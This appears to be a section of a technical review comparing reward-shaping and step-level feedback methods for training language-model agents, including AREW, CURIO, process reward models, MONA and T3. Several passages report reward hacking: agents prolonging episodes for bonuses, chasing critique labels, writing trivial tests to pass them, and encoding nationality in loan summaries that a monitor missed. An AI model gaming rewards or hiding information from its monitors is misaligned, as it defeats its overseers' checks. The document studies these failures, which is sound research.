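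Klassen (2016) illustrates this problem in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a row of positions that has the goal at one end. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then add up to $(3-1) - 1 = 1$ point, so an agent that goes back and forth forever can collect more than one that finishes.

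Step rewards can make a longer episode worth more than a short one, even though language-model agents usually have a limit on the number of turns. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that an agent can earn repeatedly, which can favour long episodes or delayed endings, from one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. A one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

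Directional critiques are especially easy to accumulate because they don't measure how much an update improves the guess. In the film task, an agent that understands the user's preferences could move its guess to the right place in one update and earn one +1. If it took eight smaller updates to get there, it would earn eight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the slow agent would get 0.8 for its updates and the fast one 0.1, although both end with the same guess.

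### Rewards that cancel over an episode

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and rewards each move from $s$ to $s'$ by the change:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Their theorem states that the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward, for any potential, even a badly chosen one. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, an extra reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal.

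The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Over an episode of $H$ steps the extra rewards are

$$(\Phi_1-\Phi_0)+(\Phi_2-\Phi_1)+\dots+(\Phi_H-\Phi_{H-1}) = \Phi_H-\Phi_0.$$

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. (With discounting, the sum is $\gamma^H\Phi_H - \Phi_0$.) The agent can't change the starting potential, so if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the total is always $-\Phi_0$ and the extra rewards can't alter which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses this condition on the final potential for tasks of finite length, and adds that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row give the agent 3 points for each move forward and take away 3 for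 each move back, so going back and forth no longer earns a net reward.

The guarantee has a drawback for a self-locked agent. As Klassen notes, the extra reward lowers both $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ by exactly $\Phi(s)$ for every policy, not just the best one, so their difference, the advantage, stays the same. If an agent ignores every reply, the true advantage of its questions therefore remains zero under any potential-based reward.

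Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning by making the advantage easier to estimate. If the potential equaled the value of the best policy, that policy's value under the new reward would be zero everywhere, and the critic would have much less to learn. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates of that value in their experiments, such as the distance to the goal in a grid. But with the PPO settings that Zou and colleagues chose, the advantage is the return minus the critic's forecast, so a potential would only act as another baseline.

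A developer could make the critiques fit the theorem by using the running total of the labels as the potential and subtracting that total at the last step. An agent with eight positive and two negative labels, worth 0.1 each, would gain 0.6 during the episode and lose 0.6 at the end. Extra positive labels would then not raise the agent's total reward, but the labels would also have no average effect on what it learns.

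### A potential based on what the agent has learned

Researchers have recently returned to using potentials to train conversational agents. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURIO, which rewards an agent for finding out what kind of user it is talking to. In the main experiment, the agent is a teacher, and a second language model plays a student with one of two learning styles, but the teacher doesn't know which. After each turn, a third model, Gemma 7B, reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each style. The potential is the probability it gives the student's true style, so a turn that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.3, which the training program multiplies by 9 before adding it to the ordinary reward.

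AREW's general rule for belief labels and CURIO both use the change in confidence in the right answer. AREW takes the sign of the change in the agent's stated confidence, while CURIO takes the size of the change and gets the confidence from a separate model. CURIO therefore needs a list of possible user types and a classifier that can tell them apart.

Wan and colleagues compared three such rewards with ordinary training. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge which conversation in each pair suited the student better and, separately, which had higher overall quality.

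| Reward for each turn | Wins against ordinary training, fit to the student | Wins against ordinary training, quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the probability of the true style | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Rise in the logarithm of that probability | 74% | 57.5% |
| The probability itself, less one half | 63% | 40.5% |

The last reward isn't a difference of potentials. Once the classifier has identified the student's style, every further turn earns the same reward again, so the teacher learned to prolong its conversations, as the bicycle agent learned to circle. Teachers trained on the rise in log-probability didn't prolong theirs, because longer conversations earned no extra reward. In a direct comparison of quality, they beat the teachers trained on the probability itself 81.25% of the time.

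Wan and colleagues cite a version of the theorem for partially observable tasks and conclude that adding these differences as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. But the rewards, as they define them, don't subtract the final potential. Without discounting, they add up to the probability of the student's true style at the end minus its probability at the start, so the teacher is rewarded for identifying that style.

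The results suggest that much of the improvement came from this leftover reward. The ordinary reward didn't depend on the student's style, and Wan and colleagues say that maximising it harms personalisation. If the extra rewards had cancelled completely, they could have made the teacher more attentive only by changing how training went, not its aim. CURIO may have succeeded partly because it changed the objective, which in this case needed to change.

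They also tried rewarding the classifier's certainty about the student's style, whether or not it had identified the right one. Some teachers trained this way pushed students towards one style, insisting on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories. The MediQ rule for updates after an informative reply has a similar weakness, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent is right.

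### Each decision answers for its own label

The guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply to AREW, even though AREW's corrections add up to zero in every episode. Their theorem concerns rewards, and a reward counts towards every decision that came before it. If a program treated AREW's corrections as rewards and credited each decision with the episode's total, as GRPO does, the corrections would cancel out. AREW instead applies each correction only to its own decision. The labels can therefore reinforce a good question that the outcome reward would not, but they can also favour a worse question over a better one, as in the voltmeter example.

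The difference from an intermediate reward is clearest in the number that multiplies each decision's gradient. With the labels in the reward and no discounting, it is

$$A_t + \alpha\Big(\sum_{k\ge t} z_k - B_t\Big),$$

where $B_t$ is the critic's forecast of the remaining labels. Now suppose that labels, unlike the final reward, had a discount factor of zero, so that a decision got no credit for anything after its own label. Without the forecast, the number would be $A_t + \alpha z_t$. AREW uses $A_t + \lambda u_t$, which is the same thing except that the size of the bonus depends on how many labels of each sign the episode contains. It therefore acts much like a reward in which each decision answers only for its own label, while the outcome advantage $A_t$ still reflects everything up to the diagnosis.

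Suppose an agent asks two informative questions and then three useless ones. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the labels have these effects:

| Question | Label | Added to its return by an intermediate reward | AREW's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| 2 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.15 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.3 | −0.10 |
| 4 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |

With the intermediate reward, the two good questions lose credit because of the bad ones that followed. If the early questions had no influence on the later ones, these effects would average out over many episodes, but they would add noise until then. If twenty labels remain and each is random, their sum has a standard deviation of about 4.5, or 0.45 after multiplying by $\alpha$. That is almost as large as the standard deviation of the final reward, which is 0.5 for an agent that is right half the time.

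AREW also gives a good question its bonus when the update that follows fails. In the isoniazid example, an intermediate reward would instead credit the question with both its own +1 and the −1 for the failed update. The two cancel, so poor belief tracking would again hide the value of a good question.

AREW ignores how a step affects later critiques. The voltmeter question gets −1, but it may lead to three later questions that each get +1 and that the agent couldn't otherwise have asked. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an intermediate reward would credit the voltmeter question with $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, while AREW would count only the −1. Unless the outcome reward makes up for it, the agent learns to avoid this kind of groundwork.

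Unlike AREW, shaping also lets an agent increase its return by collecting more labels. With eight positive and two negative labels, shaping at 0.1 per label adds 0.6 to the return. Sixteen positive and four negative labels would add 1.2, which is more than the reward for a correct diagnosis. In AREW, the positive corrections add up to $\lambda$ in both episodes, and the negative ones to $-\lambda$. In the film task, AREW would divide the same total among the creeping agent's eight updates instead of giving it eight times as much.

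Even with this limit, an agent can still have a reason to prolong an episode. Suppose it can either give its diagnosis or ask one more question that will get a +1 label. The diagnosis has no label, so AREW favours the question whenever the episode also contains a negative label. The bonus for each question shrinks as the number of positive labels grows, but it never reaches zero.

Other recent methods add their signal at different points. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) adds rewards for individual tokens before the program computes the advantages, so later rewards can affect earlier decisions. *PGPO* (2026) is closer to AREW because it converts a one-step difference in potential into an advantage signal. It estimates the potential of a situation from a group of attempts that share that situation. If that potential were exactly the expected final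 reward, the one-step difference would be the correct credit for the step, and a directional critique could be seen as a guess at its sign that takes little computation.

### Feedback that goes to the policy

The idea of keeping advice out of the reward comes from earlier work on agents that learn from human trainers. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, trained agents with both a task reward and a person's signals of approval and disapproval. They compared several ways of combining these on small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. One method added the predicted human signal to the reward. Others left the reward alone and used the prediction only when the agent chose an action, either by giving a bonus to actions the person would approve of or by sometimes picking the action with the highest predicted approval. Methods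 that influenced the choice of action generally did better than those that changed the values the agent learned for its actions.

In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated each piece of feedback as evidence about whether an action is right. Suppose a trainer's labels are correct with probability $C$, and an action in some situation has received $\Delta$ more positive labels than negative ones. The probability that the action is right is then

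$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$ and two more positive labels than negative, this probability is 94%. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own experience and uses the result to choose an action. Extra labels can make the agent more certain, but the probability can't exceed 100%, and the labels add no reward for the agent to collect. In tests on simplified versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with simulated feedback, the method handled sparse and inconsistent labels better than the methods it was compared with. However, it relies on counting labels for the same action in the same situation, and a language-model agent seldom encounters exactly the same conversation twice.

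Of these methods, COACH is mathematically the closest to AREW. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), after finding that people judge an action relative to how the learner currently behaves. A dog trainer, for example, praises the first successful attempt at a trick more than the hundredth. The advantage also depends on the learner's current behaviour, so COACH uses the person's feedback in place of the advantage in the policy gradient. The team used it to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

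AREW adds its labels to an existing advantage instead of replacing it. Unlike a human trainer, who can become stricter as the agent improves, AREW uses fixed rules, but nobody has to watch the training.

### The same labels used both ways

Zou and colleagues compared AREW with an intermediate reward built from the same labels. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with PPO on the gated film task with three attributes and on the harder version of the FloDial troubleshooting task. To test how label errors affect the methods, they also flipped the sign of each label with a probability of 20% or 50%.

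| Task | Labels flipped | Outcome reward only | Intermediate reward | AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film task | none | 18.33 | 73.67 | 80.33 |
| Film task | 20% | 18.33 | 32.33 | 65.00 |
| Film task | 50% | 18.33 | 18.33 | 30.30 |
| FloDial-Hard | none | 21.33 | 33.00 | 36.00 |
| FloDial-Hard | 20% | 21.33 | 28.00 | 29.00 |
| FloDial-Hard | 50% | 21.33 | 21.00 | 23.30 |

With clean labels, most of the improvement comes from having critiques at all. The intermediate reward achieves 55.34 of AREW's 62-point gain (89%) on the film task and 11.67 of its 14.67-point gain (80%) on FloDial-Hard. The scores come in steps of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test cases for each task. If so, the difference between the two methods is about two standard errors on the film task (almost 7 points) and less than one on FloDial-Hard (3 points).

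The case for AREW rests mainly on the film task with 20% of the labels flipped, where it leads by almost 33 points. It makes sense that AREW leads here, given how errors spread through the return, but the size of the lead is less reliable. AREW scored only 40.0 in the same task with 10% of the labels flipped, and fewer errors shouldn't have made it worse. Training runs evidently differ a lot for reasons other than label quality. The results with 50% flipped also suggest this, because AREW scored 12 points more than training on the outcome alone even though such labels contain no information. On FloDial-Hard, AREW's lead with noisy labels is 1 to 2 points.

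The comparison on FloDial-Hard may also leave out the labels on updates. AREW's 36.00 is the score that Zou and colleagues report elsewhere for labels on questions only, while AREW with labels on both questions and updates scored 42.33. They say the two methods use the same labels, so the intermediate reward probably used only question labels too. Its score on this task with both kinds of label is unknown.

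A fair test would also give the intermediate reward a well-chosen strength. Zou and colleagues report neither the strength $\alpha$ they used nor a search for a good one, although they trained AREW at several strengths and found that too strong a correction could make training collapse. The choice matters at least as much for an intermediate reward. With twenty labels in an episode, $\alpha = 0.1$ would let the labels add or subtract up to 2 points, twice the reward for success. Noisy labels might have hurt performance less with a smaller $\alpha$, and a developer could have reduced it during training. The baseline's weakness with noisy labels may therefore come partly from the choice of $\alpha$.

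The experiment also doesn't show which feature of AREW helps. Unlike the baseline, AREW keeps labels from affecting earlier steps, divides them by their number within each episode, and leaves the critic's target unchanged. Testing an intermediate reward with a discount factor of zero for the labels would have isolated the effect of the first difference. Zou and colleagues accept that potential-based rewards or well-calibrated step rewards may work well, and object only to adding rough labels directly to the return.

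### Do agents chase the labels?

Critique chasing means producing steps that earn positive labels without improving the result. To provoke it, Zou and colleagues flipped only negative labels, turning each into a positive one with a probability of 30% or 50%. At the end of training, they divided the number of tokens in steps with positive labels by the number in steps with negative ones, counting the flipped labels as positive. These are the results on the film task with three attributes:

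| Negative labels flipped | Method | Positive-to-negative ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Intermediate reward | 5.94 | 23.33 |
| 30% | AREW | 1.58 | 30.67 |
| 50% | Intermediate reward | 7.26 | 17.33 |
| 50% | AREW | 4.22 | 26.00 |

The agents with the intermediate reward had more positive labels and lower scores. At 50% they did slightly worse than the agent trained on the outcome alone, which scored 18.33. Zou and colleagues conclude that these agents pursued the corrupted labels more aggressively.

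The arithmetic suggests a somewhat different explanation: the agents with the intermediate reward earned more genuine positive labels than AREW's agents and still made worse guesses about the user. The flips are random, so an agent can't seek them out. If every step deserved −1, flipping 30% of the labels would give a ratio of only $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$. A ratio of 5.94 requires about 79% of the tokens to be in steps that deserved +1 before any flipping, compared with about 45% for AREW. At the higher flip rate, the figures are about 76% and 62%.

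This is critique chasing in the plain sense, but the agents were apparently satisfying the labelling rule rather than exploiting the false labels. For example, they might have asked many comparison questions that involved a trade-off but used the replies poorly, because the flipped labels hid many of the penalties for bad belief updates. The ratio counts tokens, so longer text in the steps with positive labels could also have raised it. Counting questions and belief updates separately would help distinguish these explanations.

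AREW tolerated the false labels better than the intermediate reward did, but still poorly. Flipping 30% of the negative labels to positive cut its score from 80.33 to 30.67, erasing about four-fifths of its gain over the outcome reward.

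## How does it differ from process supervision and other step-level feedback?

In process supervision, people judge each step an agent takes, or a model trained to imitate their judgements does. A directional critique also judges a step, so AREW is a weak form of process supervision. Its labels come from simple rules, which agents can satisfy without getting better results. Most other forms use a learned judge, and their judgements usually carry more information than a sign.

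### Judging the steps of a solution

Process supervision of language models began with mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. One version imitated solutions written by people, and another was trained by reinforcement learning from the final answer alone. They got final answers wrong at similar rates, 22.3% and 23.5%.

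Their reasoning differed more. When the final answer was right, 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on answers. One of these solutions included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a process reward model (PRM), a language model that reads part of a solution and predicts whether the steps so far are correct. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model only on whether each solution ended in the right answer. After reinforcement learning with either reward model, less than 6% of the solutions with correct answers contained wrong steps.

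The outcome reward model did well because it had largely learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier than calculating the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In a medical interview, a useless question can easily precede a correct diagnosis, so a reward model trained on outcomes would probably be worse at telling good questions from bad ones.

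*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Each label is positive, negative or neutral, the same three values a directional critique can take. But each label records whether a step is correct and reasonable, and the labels are used to train a judge, not the model that writes the solutions.

The judge gives each step a probability of being correct and multiplies these to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with 98% for every step scores 0.82, but if one of those steps gets 30% instead, the score drops to 0.25. Lightman and colleagues used a judge built on GPT-4 to choose among many solutions to each problem, and solved 78.2% of 500 test problems from MATH, a harder benchmark.

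*Let's Verify Step by Step* deliberately left out reinforcement learning. It shows that a process reward model (PRM) can pick a good solution from a large, fixed set. Training a model against a PRM is harder, because the model can change its behaviour to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

### Limits of a learned judge

Reliable step labels are still hard to get, even though developers can now produce labels automatically. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a central bottleneck in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*. They tried a new source of labels in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. They found that the quality of a reasoning step is related to how strongly the model favours the chosen subnetworks. Routing-based predictors of bad steps beat predictors based on the model's confidence in its words in 13 of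 18 comparisons.

Deng and colleagues used these scores to train a PRM, which then picked the weakest step in a solution so that another model could rewrite the solution from that step onward. This improved results on mathematics, code and logic, among other tasks. Like Lightman and colleagues, they tested the PRM without training a model to maximize its scores.

Training against a PRM is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model can learn to exploit patterns in the judge's scores without reasoning better. Judges may also fail on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing PRMs typically failed to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to criticise each step.

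Researchers have extended PRMs to other subjects. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, checks the steps of biological laboratory protocols. But according to *PRO-Step* (2026), most PRM research still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. An agent that retrieves documents also needs its steps checked against the retrieved text, because a step can be logically valid but unsupported by that text.

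Judging whether each step is correct wouldn't be enough for an agent that asks questions. Asking a patient which hand they write with isn't an error, so a correctness check gives no reason to reject the question, even if the answer wouldn't help.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned judge, which predicts whether a step is good, from a program that checks a stated condition. AREW's rules are mostly programs. They need no annotators or trained judge, and a developer can read a rule and anticipate how an agent might exploit it. But the MediQ rule doesn't reject the question about the writing hand either.

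### Measuring progress

A judge can also score a step by its progress, which *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines as the change the step makes in the chance of reaching a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, a step from a promising position lowers the chance of success by 0.05, and a step from a worse position raises it by 0.20. A judge that scores progress would rate the second step higher, whereas one that scores only the resulting position may rate the harmful first step higher.

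The chance of success depends on who finishes the solution. If the agent finishes it, progress equals the agent's own advantage, which the policy gradient already uses, so adding it again provides no new information. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different policy, the prover, written $\mu$. Each step's gradient is multiplied by

$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the agent's expected final reward after the step, $A^\mu$ is the prover's advantage, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition.

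This is close to AREW's $A_t + \lambda u_t$. Replacing $Q^\pi$ with the agent's advantage only subtracts a baseline, which leaves the average update unchanged. In both formulas, the added term for a step applies only to that step. The main difference is that $A^\mu$ estimates how much progress the step made, while $u_t$ depends only on the signs and number of the labels.

The prover has to be good enough to succeed sometimes, but not so good that it succeeds after any step. One option is to use the agent itself as the prover, letting it try $K$ times and keeping the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If a step raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.10, the chance of success in eight attempts rises from 0.34 to 0.57, so the step's value is much easier to see. But if a step raises $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95, at least one of the eight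 attempts almost always succeeds either way, so the results don't show that the step helped.

Repeated attempts wouldn't help an agent that ignores every reply, because its questions don't affect its result. Such an agent needs a prover that uses the replies, like the ideal updater in AREW's theory. A directional critique is a rough guess at whether a question's value to such a prover is positive or negative.

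Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict the prover's advantage and used the predictions in reinforcement learning with Gemma 2 models. This gave over 6% higher accuracy than an outcome reward model and needed five to six times fewer training samples. Earlier PRMs with automatic labels had gained only 1% to 2%. The experiments used math problems that contain all the necessary information, so they don't show how well a prover would judge the value of asking a question.

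Some researchers estimate step values during reinforcement learning instead of training a judge. The program completes a partial solution many times and counts how many completions succeed. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses this approach and describes it as a way to reduce reward hacking. For active reasoning, the result again depends on which agent completes the episode. If the self-locked agent does, a good question will get no credit, however many completions are run.

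### MONA: approval without later rewards

All these methods can be combined with a final reward that reaches every earlier step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut that connection. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. For an action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, training maximises only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

$r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a program. Training does not credit an action with later rewards, so the agent learns to plan ahead only in ways the overseer approves of.

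The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a combination of steps that the developer doesn't want. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model was rewarded for correct tests in the first step and for passing them in the second. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem.

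MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the code's later success, so the agent gained nothing by making the tests easy. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary agent's, but its code did better on tests that the agent had not written.

In another experiment, the agent summarized each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues had made nationality a perfect predictor of the correct decision. The ordinary agent learned to encode it in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor, which looked for mentions of nationality, did not detect this. MONA's agent did not learn the code, because its reward for the summary did not depend on the decision that followed.

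AREW would not remove the incentive for either hack, because its outcome advantage $A_t$ still credits an early step with later rewards. In the programming task, a −1 label on trivial tests could offset that credit, but someone would first have to write a rule that recognised trivial tests. MONA is meant for cases in which nobody can recognise the bad plan.

AREW's added term resembles MONA in one respect, because each label affects only its own decision. But many of the labels would not qualify as MONA's approval, which must not depend on an action's observed consequences. The MediQ rule, for example, depends on the patient's reply, although the film-task rule for questions would qualify.

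Farquhar and colleagues tested why this restriction matters. In the loan task, they based approval on whether a fixed copy of the model made the right decision. The agent being trained then learned to hide nationality in ways that influenced the fixed copy, and the hack returned.

MONA could also stop poor belief tracking from obscuring the value of a good question, because the overseer would assign the question's credit. But the final result could then no longer correct the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer approved of asking which hand a patient writes with, the agent would keep asking. AREW keeps the outcome reward, which may eventually discourage such questions if the agent learns to use better ones.

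MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that just listed the expected output for each test. An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

### Giving each turn its own credit

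Other methods keep the final reward as the goal but try to divide the credit among turns more accurately. GiGPO, IGPO, SWEET-RL, SPA-RL and RLVMR, all from 2025, differ in where they get the credit for each turn.

| Method | Source of a turn's credit | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Comparison of different actions taken from the same situation | Situations that recur across attempts |
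| IGPO | Rise in the agent's own probability of the correct answer | The correct answer and an extra calculation each turn |
| SWEET-RL | A critic that sees information hidden from the agent | The hidden information and a trained critic |
| SPA-RL | A model that divides the final reward among the steps | A trained reward model |
| RLVMR | Rules about how the agent reasons, for example whether it plans | Reasoning in a form that a program can check |

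Because of these limitations, the methods suit different tasks. GiGPO suits household simulators, where the same situation often recurs and gives it many actions to compare. It is less suited to medical interviews, because two interviews seldom share the same wording after a few turns. IGPO suits tasks with a known answer, but not research reports, which have no single answer whose probability the agent could calculate.

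For self-locking, it matters more whether a turn's credit depends on the agent using the reply. When the agent asks about medicines, hears about isoniazid and ignores it, the probability it assigns to the correct diagnosis doesn't change, so IGPO would give the question no credit. GiGPO would give it none either, because interviews with this question would succeed no more often than those without it.

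SPA-RL has a similar weakness. Its step rewards, as Zou and colleagues describe them, must add up to the final reward. If the question never affects that reward, a model trained to divide it among the steps is unlikely to give the question any credit. SWEET-RL's critic could use the hidden information to identify isoniazid as important, but if it was trained only on interviews in which the agent ignored such replies, it might rate the question as worthless.

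A fixed rule avoids this problem, though it may reward the wrong questions. Methods that measure the agent's own progress may suit an agent that already uses the replies it gets, while a fixed rule is more useful for one that doesn't. This comparison follows from how the methods assign credit. Confirming it would take an experiment that starts every method from the same self-locked agent.

### T3: stopping an episode early

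T3 uses similar rules to decide when to end a training episode. Zou and colleagues, who introduced T3, argue that once an agent's belief has strayed far enough from the truth, its later questions produce no progress. They call this condition a belief trap, and T3 ends the episode when a task-specific signal suggests that the agent is in one.

In one task, the agent has to guess a hidden number. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. If the feedback shows that the number doesn't contain a 7 and the agent then guesses a number with a 7 in it, T3 ends the episode because the guess contradicts what the agent has already learned.

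The unproductive turns waste computation, and Zou and colleagues argue that they can also turn the advantages of good early questions negative. If the later forecasts count almost fully, their condition for this is

$$\kappa\rho L > \Delta.$$

$L$ is the number of turns in the trap, and $\rho$ is the minimum average fall per turn in the agent's belief in the truth. $\kappa$ is the smallest rate at which the critic's forecast changes with that belief, and $\Delta$ is the number of turns from the good question to the trap.

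This condition can't hold for a task with rewards of 0 and 1 if the critic's forecasts also stay between 0 and 1. The belief is a probability, so its total fall, which is at least $\rho L$, can't exceed 1. $\kappa$ can't exceed 1 either, because the forecast would otherwise cover a range greater than 1. The left side is therefore at most 1, while $\Delta$ is at least 1.

The measurements therefore support the argument better. In failed episodes from two tasks, the average advantages of early tokens drifted downward, and ending episodes early reduced the drift. A long unproductive ending can also reduce the credit that early questions receive simply by making failure more likely.

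T3 improved 17 of 18 results across five tasks and three training algorithms. In the number-guessing task, it raised the success rate from 61.26% to 91.36% with GRPO and from 91.62% to 93.98% with PPO. It also reduced the tokens generated during training by up to 34%.

If an agent repeats a question, T3 might end the episode, while AREW would give the repeated question −1 and let the agent continue. T3 assigns credit to the turns before the cut from the outcome alone, so it doesn't distinguish useful questions from useless ones among those turns. Ending the episode also prevents the agent from recovering, which is a drawback when the signal is wrong.

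The benefits of T3 and AREW might not add up if the two methods were combined. If T3 cut every episode just before the agent's first bad question, no negative question labels would remain, and AREW's positive question labels would have no effect without negative ones to contrast with.

### A teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation replaces the rule with a stronger model, the teacher. The agent, or student, produces its own episodes, and the teacher calculates the probability it would give each of the student's choices. Training then reinforces the choices to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does. "On-policy" means that the student learns from situations it reached itself, not from examples of the teacher's behaviour.

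Zou and colleagues show that this method and AREW can use the same form of update. Each multiplies the gradient of a decision by $A_t + c_t$, the outcome advantage plus a local coefficient. Write $h_t$ for the text so far, $d_t$ for the student's decision, $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\nu$ for the teacher. The coefficient is then

$$c_t = \begin{cases}\beta \log \dfrac{\nu(d_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_\theta(d_t\mid h_t)} & \text{in on-policy distillation,}\\[2ex] \lambda u_t & \text{in AREW.}\end{cases}$$

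Suppose the student has a 5% probability of asking about medicines, the teacher has a 20% probability, and $\beta$ is 1. The coefficient is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so the question becomes more likely. If the teacher's probability were 1%, the coefficient would be $\log 0.2$, or about −1.61, and the question would become less likely.

Unlike a directional critique, the teacher's coefficient varies in size with how strongly the two models disagree, and it reaches zero when they agree on every choice. AREW's labels have no such stopping point, so they can keep correcting the agent after it has learned to ask good questions. In distillation, however, the student learns to copy the teacher's questions even when they are poor.

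The teacher adds computation because it must process every situation the student reaches, while a rule that checks for a repeated question needs almost none. The developer also needs a teacher that is better at the task than the student and whose token probabilities the training program can access. Many commercial services don't provide these probabilities in full.

Zou and colleagues argue that distillation may be inefficient for a self-locked agent. A weak student keeps producing interviews with little useful information, so much of the teacher's feedback is on poor histories. If the student has asked four useless questions, the teacher can discourage a fifth, but the student may rarely ask the question that the teacher would reinforce. Errors may also accumulate over an episode and make the teacher's feedback less reliable.

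Zou and colleagues support the last point with work by Zhong and colleagues (2026) on language models that use tools, where a bad tool call could lead to further errors and widen the gap between student and teacher. That work is evidence of a related problem, but it doesn't compare distillation with AREW. Zou and colleagues' main experiments compare AREW with PPO, GRPO and GSPO, and don't include a distilled agent.

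The argument also applies partly to AREW, which trains on the same weak agent's episodes. When every question in an interview gets −1, AREW doesn't correct any of them, whereas a teacher can still distinguish the less bad ones. If the program uses the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, they can even steer the student towards a question it didn't ask. A fair test would start both methods from the same self-locked agent and compare their results with the same amount of computation.

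### Written critiques and choices between actions

A written critique can explain what is wrong with a step. In *STRIDE* (2026), a trained verifier reads a mathematical solution, analyzes each step in writing and marks it correct or incorrect. *PRO-Step* trains a judge that explains its reasoning before scoring a step. Such feedback could tell an agent that it failed to consider the side effects of isoniazid, whereas a −1 would only discourage the agent's update. But a written explanation can be wrong, and producing one for every turn takes much more computation than checking a rule.

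*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent itself to judge actions. At each step of an expert demonstration, the untrained agent proposes an alternative action. The agent then sees both actions in random order and receives a reward for choosing the expert's. It has to reason before choosing, but the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning it writes.

This training, called ACT, comes before the usual imitation of expert actions and any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. ACT raised scores by an average of 5.85 points when followed by imitation alone, and by 4.12 points when followed by both imitation and reinforcement learning.

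The gains varied widely between tasks. With the full training sequence, Olmo's score on the science tasks rose from 12.44 to 21.67. Its shopping score rose only from 23.40 to 24.13, which is less than the variation between training runs. ACT also did not replace training the model to act. Qwen succeeded in 62.14% of the household tasks after ACT alone, compared with 85.71% after imitation alone.

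ACT compares two actions in the same situation, so it could favour the question about medicines over the one about the patient's writing hand, which the MediQ rule can't do. But ACT needs expert demonstrations and assumes that the expert's action is better than the agent's. If the agent suggests a different question that is just as good, ACT still rewards it for rejecting its own question.

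## How much does it improve agents?

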